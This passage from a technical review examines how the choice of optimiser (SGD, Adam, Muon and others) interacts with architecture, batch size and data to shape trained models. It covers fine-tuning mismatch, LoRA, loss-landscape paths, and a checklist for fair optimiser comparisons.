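They compared the predictions themselves by calculating the root-mean-square difference between two models' forecasts. They then trained every combination from three shared sets of starting weights, with the batches in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons between optimisers on the same architecture, the forecasts differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as those from repeated runs with one optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon on the transformer, where changing the optimiser made no more difference than repeating the run.

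This design largely rules out starting weights and data order as the explanation. The two models' forecasts differed by 5.0 to 16.7 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent of that typical error.

The disagreement is real but small compared with the part of volatility that no model predicted. If two forecasts f and g have the same mean squared error, averaging them lowers that error by a quarter of the mean of (f − g)². Even with a difference of 16.7 per cent, averaging would reduce the squared error by only 0.7 per cent.

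The researchers also estimated how much each of the 100 days contributed to the forecasts. Recurrent networks trained with Adam relied more on recent days, while those trained with Muon also relied noticeably on a band of days further back.

Small differences between forecasts can still affect decisions, because they can change how a trader ranks the stocks. The researchers sorted stocks into five portfolios each day by predicted volatility. Two fully connected networks gave similar returns for the risk taken, with Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411 before trading costs. But one replaced 16.3 per cent of its portfolio each day and the other 10.5 per cent, so the first needed about 55 per cent more trading.

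That figure comes from single trained models and a period that includes their training data, so it is weaker evidence than the paired comparison of forecasts. SGD led to the least trading for convolutional and recurrent networks, and Muon did for fully connected ones.

The models were also matched more closely on held-out error than on training progress. When the researchers continued training a fully connected network at a tenth of SGD's learning rate, its sharpness rose from about 29 to 85 and its loss kept falling. This fits the stability limit on sharpness, but also means that SGD hadn't reached a minimum. Some of the differences between optimisers might therefore shrink or change with longer training or another learning-rate schedule.

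### Switching optimiser for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a new task or new text. If pretraining with different optimisers leaves different structures in the weights, the best optimiser for fine-tuning might depend on which one was used for pretraining. Qu and colleagues tested this on their two 561-million-parameter language models, one pretrained with Adam and one with Muon.

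They fine-tuned both models on WikiText-2 with each optimiser. The table gives the best perplexity on held-out text as a fraction of the model's perplexity before fine-tuning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | **0.716** | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | **0.710** |
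| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When fine-tuning could change all the weights, each model did better with the optimiser used to pretrain it, so neither optimiser was better for both models. Switching optimisers raised the final perplexity by about 3.2 per cent for the model pretrained with Muon and 1.3 per cent for the one pretrained with Adam.

When fine-tuning a given model, the researchers started both optimisers from the same weights, tried a range of learning rates for each, and averaged over three runs. The two pretrained models had similar benchmark scores, but the researchers didn't match them on loss. They compared the best held-out result of each fine-tuning run, not results at equal training loss.

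The proposed remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, LoRA with rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Qu and colleagues suspect that the wrong optimiser disrupts what the model learned in pretraining, so LoRA should reduce the disruption by limiting how the weights can change.

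LoRA reduced the penalty for switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning by 39 per cent for the model pretrained with Muon and by 78 per cent for the model pretrained with Adam. On the model pretrained with Adam, LoRA made the results slightly worse for both optimisers, and the penalty shrank because Adam's results worsened more than Muon's. On the model pretrained with Muon, LoRA improved fine-tuning with Adam, from 0.739 to 0.733.

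The effect was larger on mathematics problems with Llama 2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta pretrained with Adam. When all its weights were fine-tuned, the model solved 61.7 per cent of the test problems with Adam and 57.4 per cent with Muon. With LoRA, it solved about 59.6 per cent whichever optimiser was used. Muon's disadvantage was much smaller for code, and there was none for common-sense reasoning.

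Muon also caused slightly more forgetting. Average accuracy on five common-sense benchmarks fell from 63.5 per cent before the mathematics training to 56.8 per cent with Adam and 55.4 per cent with Muon. The model trained with Muon learned less mathematics and lost more of its earlier ability, as we'd expect if Muon disrupts existing knowledge. With LoRA, the averages were 57.7 per cent for Adam and 56.9 per cent for Muon.

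The experiments did not include a Llama 2-7B pretrained with Muon, so Muon might simply be worse at this kind of mathematics training. Only the smaller models, which were trained with both optimisers at both stages, provide direct evidence of a mismatch. LoRA also helps less as its rank rises. On the mathematics task, Muon did about as well as Adam or better at low and moderate ranks but got worse at high ones. Qu and colleagues leave open why the drop in performance varies so much between tasks.

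### Low-loss paths between AdamW and Muon

Different solutions reached by two optimisers could lie in separate valleys or in different parts of one connected region. Zhang and colleagues, who constructed a small two-layer example that separates AdamW's solutions from Muon's, also studied when such solutions connect.

They proved that in wide enough two-layer ReLU networks, all the perfect fits within the limit set by one optimiser's weight decay are connected, so you can move gradually between any two of them without raising the loss or breaking the limit. But in their small construction, a path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution must pass through a squared loss of at least ½.

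To find out which case looks more like a language model, they trained small GPT-2 models with 30 to 50 million parameters on about a billion tokens. They trained the models independently and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser and data set.

Averaging the weights of two such models can give a poor result even if they compute nearly the same function, because their hidden units may be in a different order. The researchers first aligned the units, then connected the models with a path of two straight segments. They trained the point where the segments meet to keep the loss low along the path.

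On an indirect path between two models trained with the same optimiser, the largest rise in loss above a straight line between the losses at the two ends averaged 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the data set. On a direct path, it was 0.18 to 0.45. The loss rose almost as little on the path from an AdamW model to a Muon model. It was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end and at most 3.55 at the reported points in between. Over the same path, the stable rank of the weight matrix examined rose from 60.6 to 139.9.

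In these models, the optimisers therefore produce weights with different structures, though apparently within the same valley. A low-loss path between two solutions is not evidence that they behave alike. In the two-weight linear example, a zero-loss path also joins the solutions of gradient descent and sign descent, yet they put the new input in different classes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models from the middle of the AdamW–Muon path on text from a different source. These models had a lower loss than a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, so combining solutions from different optimisers might help with unfamiliar data. However, a model can have a lower loss than this average and still do worse than the better of the two original models.

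## From 2024: separating the optimiser from the architecture, the data and the batch size

Even a careful comparison of two optimisers usually covers only a few networks. When researchers design a network, they keep the layers, activation functions and learning-rate schedules that work with the optimiser they use. Convolutional networks matured while SGD with momentum was the standard way to train image classifiers. Transformers relied on Adam from the start, and *Is your batch size the problem?* cites a 2020 report by Xiong and colleagues that SGD could not train transformer language models at all. A test on one network therefore partly measures how well each optimiser suits a design developed with one of them.

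The best-studied case is Adam's lead over SGD on language models, for which researchers have proposed several explanations, each based on a single cause. Most of this work measures how fast the training loss falls. It still matters for understanding which solution a network learns, because researchers must rule out the architecture, the data and the batch size before they can credit an optimiser with a better solution.

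### Rare words

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) attributed much of Adam's lead to rare words. The frequency of the kth most common word in a text is roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare words are very numerous and together make up a large share of the text. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all words.

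They explain this with a model that has one weight per word. Each word's loss is ½w², multiplied by the word's frequency π, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 1 − ηπ. If one word has a frequency of 10 per cent and another 0.01 per cent, a step size of 10 fits the common word in one step, and a step size above 20 makes its weight diverge. With a step size of 10, the rare word's weight shrinks by only 0.1 per cent per step and takes 693 steps to halve. Sign descent moves both weights the same distance per step, because the frequency changes the size of the gradient but not its sign.

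The effect doesn't require text, transformers or sampling noise. Kunstner and colleagues added about 10,000 new classes to MNIST, each with five copied images marked by a barcode in the corner, so half the images belonged to rare classes. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam improved on both halves. On the original MNIST, both optimisers brought the loss to zero.

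Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that rare words are the only cause. They also note that gradient descent can fit rare classes quickly if the training examples are nearly at right angles to each other, because the network then learns each example independently.

### Uneven curvature and heavy-tailed noise

Another explanation concerns the architecture. *Is your batch size the problem?* cites Yushun Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that the curvature of the loss varies much more between the parts of a transformer than between those of a convolutional network. SGD uses one step size for the whole network, so the part with the greatest curvature limits how large that step can be. If the curvature is 100 in one layer and 1 in another, the step size must stay below 0.02, and the error in the second layer shrinks by less than 2 per cent per step. Adam can take suitable steps in both layers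 because it rescales the step for each weight separately.

Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed that Adam outperforms SGD because the noise in transformers' gradients is heavy-tailed, meaning that it includes occasional very large errors. One such error can make SGD change the weights by a large amount, whereas Adam's steps rarely exceed the learning rate. But Kunstner and colleagues showed in 2023 that Adam keeps its lead in full-batch training, which has no sampling noise, so heavy-tailed noise can't be the main cause.

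### Small batches remove much of Adam's lead

*Is your batch size the problem?* looked for conditions in which SGD works well on language models. It compared SGD with Adam on a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on 1.3 billion tokens, using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences and tuning the learning rate and momentum. SGD came close to Adam with the smallest batches and fell further behind as the batches grew. In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16, SGD overtook Adam on models with 410 million and one billion parameters.

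SGD's particular difficulty with rare words disappeared when the batches were small, even though word frequencies are much the same at every batch size. Rare words alone therefore can't explain Adam's lead over SGD.

Noise shortens sign descent's average step, as in Jacobs and Burkholz's account of Muon, so larger batches, which reduce the noise, help Adam more than SGD. The table gives the average movement per step, as a multiple of the learning rate, for a weight with a true gradient of 0.1 when the gradient from a single example has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

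| Batch size | Sign descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

Sign descent's average step grows with the batch size until the sign of the gradient is almost always right, while SGD's average step stays the same. With a fixed amount of data, larger batches mean fewer steps. SGD can only compensate by raising its learning rate, and the sharpest directions of the loss limit how high that can go. SGD with large batches still makes progress, but slowly, and it improved a lot when the researchers gave it more steps.

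Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, also found that the differences in loss between optimisers grew with the batch size. They trained a 30-million-parameter model on 600 million tokens, with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, using SGD without momentum, Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a variant of Adam that uses less memory). With the smallest batches, all four optimisers reached similar losses.

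### Testing the explanations together

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* tests these explanations on four kinds of data: web text, photographs, the human genome and molecules. For each kind, the researchers trained a transformer and a non-transformer network. They tuned the learning rate and momentum together at each batch size. The table gives some of the final training losses.

| Network and data | Batch size | SGD's loss compared with Adam's |
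|---|---|---|
| Transformer, web text | 1,024 | 8% higher |
| Same network with convolutions instead of attention, web text | 1,024 | 10% higher |
| Transformer, human genome | 256 | 11% higher |
| Graph transformer, molecules | 1,024 | 20% higher |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 256 | 12% lower |

Adam's lead on text doesn't depend on attention, because it remained when the researchers replaced the attention layers. It doesn't depend on rare tokens either, because Adam also led on the genome and molecule tasks. The genome model's vocabulary had five symbols: the four letters of DNA, which occur about equally often, and one that marks unread stretches. The molecule task was to predict a number, so it had no classes. On photographs, SGD did better than Adam even though the network was a transformer.

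The researchers also repeated an experiment by Kunstner and colleagues, in which a vision transformer learned to classify images and the kth most common class had a frequency proportional to 1/k. On the same data, SGD's loss was 0.183 higher than Adam's with the original network, but only 0.012 higher with a newer design and gradient clipping.

In another experiment on text, they used Adam for some layers and SGD for the rest. Using Adam only for the output layer closed 69 per cent of the gap, and using it only for the embeddings closed 33 per cent. Both layers have separate weights for each token, so these results fit the rare-word explanation. But rare words can't explain Adam's lead on the genome.

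### Changing the architecture step by step

The clearest evidence that architecture and optimiser interact comes from turning ResNet-50, a convolutional network, into something close to ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network that borrows design choices from vision transformers. The researchers made three changes:

- Layer normalisation replaced batch normalisation, so the network normalises each image separately.
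- GeLU, a smooth activation function, replaced ReLU.
- Depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately, replaced ordinary ones.

They trained every version with a batch size of 1,024 for one pass through ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million photographs. A positive number in the table means SGD had the lower training loss.

| Network | Adam's loss minus SGD's |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.797 |
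| With layer normalisation | +0.563 |
| With GeLU | +0.584 |
| With depthwise convolutions | +0.654 |
| With layer normalisation and GeLU | −0.031 |
| With all three changes | −0.720 |
| ConvNeXt | −0.925 |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU helps Adam, but this change alone leaves SGD well ahead. Adam overtakes SGD only when the network also has layer normalisation.

The three changes have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Separately, they reduce SGD's lead by 0.234, 0.213 and 0.143. Together, they put Adam ahead by 0.72, whereas adding the separate effects would leave SGD ahead by about 0.21. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a share of the gap to each design choice, or to the optimiser alone.

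The exact sizes are less reliable than the direction. The researchers tried only three learning rates for each optimiser, a factor of ten apart. Layer normalisation on its own also raised the loss by more than 1.5 with both optimisers, so that version of the network trained poorly.

### The crossover batch size

In the same study, larger batches generally shifted the advantage from SGD to Adam. The crossover batch size, at which the two reach the same loss, was highest for photographs regardless of architecture. This may help explain SGD's strong record on images. Some combinations of architecture and data had no crossover in the range tested. Adam was ahead on the genome even with a batch size of one, and SGD was ahead for ResNet-50 on photographs even with batches of 65,536.

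The crossover also depends on how Adam is tuned. In the main experiments, β₁ and β₂ were always equal. When the researchers tuned them separately on text, Adam did about as well as SGD at a batch size of 16 with β₂ = 0.999, and at a batch size of one with β₂ = 0.9999. They argue that Adam then behaves essentially like SGD. Choi and colleagues had similarly matched SGD with Adam by making ε very large.

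To explain the crossover, the researchers compare theoretical upper bounds on the size of the gradient after training on a fixed amount of data. Sign descent stands in for Adam, and gradient descent with steps of fixed length stands in for SGD with clipping. Both use momentum. Each bound includes a cost of noise, which falls as the batch grows, and a cost of taking fewer and longer steps, which rises with the batch size. The noise costs sign descent more. Which method has the lower cost of long steps depends on the curvature, because this cost is proportional to

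L₂^(3/4) for gradient descent

L∞^(3/4)/d^(1/4) for sign descent

where d is the number of weights. If the loss is quadratic and each weight has its own curvature, L₂ is the largest curvature and L∞ is the sum of all the curvatures. Long steps cost sign descent less when L∞/L₂ is below the cube root of d.

With 1,000 weights, this limit is 10. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 1 and the others have curvatures of 0.001. The ratio is then about 2, and the penalty for long steps is 0.3 times as large for sign descent as for gradient descent, so large enough batches favour sign descent. If all the curvatures are 1, the ratio is 1,000 and the penalty is 32 times as large for sign descent, so gradient descent has the smaller bound at every batch size. Uneven curvature therefore favours Adam in this model, but the benefit can outweigh the penalty for noise only if the batches are large enough.

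The model's mechanism is plausible but untested, because the researchers matched their experiments to the model's cases by which optimiser performed better, without measuring L₂ and L∞. The model also compares upper bounds, which can be far from the actual results. The bound for sign descent limits the l1 norm of the gradient, while the bound for gradient descent limits the l2 norm. The l2 norm is never larger than the l1 norm, so the comparison puts sign descent at a disadvantage.

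### A gap in speed that more training can close

The study mainly measures training loss, so it provides more evidence about speed than about which solution each optimiser reaches. The researchers also found the same effect of batch size on held-out text and photographs. But when they trained the vision transformer for 4 or 16 passes instead of one, the gap in training loss shrank, whichever optimiser had been ahead.

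They also trained a 50-million-parameter language model for 80 passes through 10 million tokens of simple stories. SGD was slower, but both optimisers brought the training loss close to zero. On a single pass through a billion tokens of web text, SGD stayed behind. The original question about which solution an optimiser selects applies to the story experiment, where the network could fit its training data almost perfectly. The question remains open for that experiment because the researchers didn't compare how the two fitted models behaved on new stories.

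### Training on each text about once

Marek and colleagues explain why language-model pre-training usually stops far from convergence. For a given amount of computation, training a larger model on less text gives a better result than training a smaller one until it stops improving. The model sees most texts about once and can't predict every next word with certainty, so it doesn't reach an interpolating solution, which would fit the training data perfectly. Implicit regularisation in this setting therefore can't mean a preference among such solutions.

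Training loss is then close to the loss on new text, so an optimiser that lowers one faster usually lowers the other faster too. A lower loss on new text is therefore not evidence of implicit regularisation.

The claim about selection has to be restated for models with equal loss. Different optimisers may lead to models that have the same average loss but make different predictions, respond differently to unfamiliar text or change differently in later training. Many settings of the weights can give the same average loss, because fixing that average imposes only one equation, rather than one for each training example. With n weights, this generally leaves a surface of n − 1 dimensions.

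### Whether models find the same words hard

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested part of this restated claim in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. Two models have relative generalisation invariance if the difference in loss between any two tokens is the same in both models. In other words, one model's loss is higher by the same amount on every token. The table shows three imaginary models tested on three tokens.

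| Model | First token | Second token | Third token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Invariance holds between A and B because B's loss is 0.1 lower on every token. It doesn't hold between B and C, although their average losses are equal, because C's loss is higher on the first two tokens and lower on the third.

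Zhang and colleagues use a concordance coefficient to measure how close two models come to invariance. After subtracting each model's average loss, they divide twice the covariance of the two sets of losses by the sum of the two variances. A value of 1 means that the losses differ only by a constant. The coefficient is 1 for A and B, and about 0.96 for B and C, even though C gives the third token 1.5 times the probability that B does. Two models can therefore score above 0.95 and still differ noticeably on individual tokens.

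Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 124 million, 700 million and 4.5 billion parameters using Adam, Adam-mini, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Scion. At each size, they used the same starting weights and the same order of training data for all six optimisers, and tuned the learning rate for each. In the smallest models, the concordance between Adam and every other optimiser rose above 0.95 after 2,000 steps, even in the worst of ten repetitions. After 10,000 steps, the losses of the Adam and Muon models differed by an almost constant 0.07. The larger models led to the same conclusions.

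Changing the training data had a much larger effect. When one model trained on web text and the other on scientific papers or computer code, the concordance stayed below 0.95 throughout, even if both used Adam. Moderate changes to the architecture mattered less. Invariance held approximately between models with different starting weights, attention designs or activation functions. It also held approximately between networks 768 and 384 units wide, but failed between widths of 768 and 64.

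This is good evidence that these six optimisers produce models that find much the same kinds of text hard. It doesn't show that the models behave alike in every respect:

- Zhang and colleagues averaged the losses over batches of text, so differences on individual tokens can cancel out.
- The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. Two models can agree on that and still differ in their other predictions.
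- They didn't include SGD, whose updates differ most from the others.
- Invariance was weaker on scientific papers and code after training on web text, and there was no clear sign of it on random tokens. These tests changed the attention design as well as the optimiser, so the optimiser may not be responsible.

They also found that the models' weights and internal activity became less similar as training continued. Similar losses therefore don't rule out the differences in forgetting and fine-tuning that other researchers found.

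Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, simplified Adam and idealised Muon can show exact invariance in a two-layer linear network. But the proof assumes that all features are equally strong. This removes one of the main known differences between gradient descent and Muon, because differences in feature strength can no longer make gradient descent learn some features before others.

### How rankings change in recent benchmarks

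Comparisons among newer optimisers also depend on the architecture. *OmniOpt* compares optimisers on CIFAR-100 using three networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, the vision transformer DeiT-S, and CAFormer-S12, which combines the two approaches. The table gives test accuracy for AdamW, Muon and two variants of Adam. Bold marks the best result among all the optimisers tested.

| Network | AdamW | AdaBelief | Adan | Muon |
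|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.56% | **80.53%** | 77.08% | 75.25% |
| DeiT-S | 72.15% | 70.66% | 76.33% | **77.38%** |
| CAFormer-S12 | 83.60% | 83.56% | **84.89%** | 84.43% |

The best optimiser was different for each network. Muon was more than five points ahead of AdamW on the vision transformer but slightly behind it on ResNet-50, so testing on only one of these networks would give a misleading impression of Muon.

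The length of the text also matters. APOLLO, an optimiser that saves memory by compressing its record of past gradients, had the lowest perplexity of 24 optimisers on a billion-parameter model that read 256 tokens at a time (13.53, compared with 14.48 for AdamW). At 32,000 tokens, its perplexity was 35.40 and AdamW's was 21.87. The two tests may also have used different amounts of training.

The benchmark provides weak evidence that loss alone doesn't determine a model's ability. SOAP, which combines Shampoo with Adam, had the lowest perplexity in seven of eight long-text comparisons, but the highest average score on common-sense questions in only three. Most score differences were below one percentage point, so chance could explain some of them.

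In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tuned five optimisers separately at each batch size and trained language models on about 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest validation loss, by up to 0.012, with batches of 128,000 to one million tokens. With batches of two million tokens, it came third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. These differences are small, but a new optimiser's reported advantage may be no larger.

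Dang and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen even with the best possible tuning. They compare SGD with Newton's method, which divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction. If the curvature in one direction is 0.01, Newton's method moves 100 times as far in that direction as SGD with the same learning rate, but it also multiplies the noise by 100. SGD can do better when batches are small and there are many noisy steps, but Newton's faster progress can matter more when batches are large and there are few steps with little noise.

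In a language model, a small fraction of directions seem to cause much of the increase in loss from large batches. Dang and colleagues increased the batch for a partly trained model from 128,000 to two million tokens, which raised the loss. They then kept small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. For most starting points, this removed 35 to 59.5 per cent of the increase in loss over the next stretch of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the increase by at most 3 per cent.

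### What a comparison needs before it can credit the optimiser

To attribute a difference between trained models to the optimiser, researchers need to control for the other causes:

- Start both runs from the same weights, use the same data in the same order, and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. The difference between optimisers should be larger than the difference between repeated runs with one optimiser.
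- Tune each optimiser separately at each batch size, including the settings that people usually leave alone. Marek and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which Adam did badly with small batches, and found that a higher β₂ solved the problem. They recommend keeping the memory of Adam's squared-gradient average constant in tokens. A β₂ of 0.95 with batches of 512 then becomes about 0.9999 with a batch size of one.
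- Test several batch sizes, once with a fixed amount of data and once with a fixed number of updates.
- Compare the models at equal training loss, or at equal held-out loss if they see each text only once. The slower optimiser may need a longer run, and both runs should finish lowering their learning rates.
- Include architectures that people developed with different optimisers, and change their components both separately and together.
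- Use more than one source of training data, and specify how the test data differ from it.
- On small problems, include random networks that fit the training data, to show how much the architecture and the data achieve without any optimiser.
- Report which optimiser trained which weights. The layers that Muon's users leave to AdamW include the ones where replacing SGD with Adam made the most difference on text.
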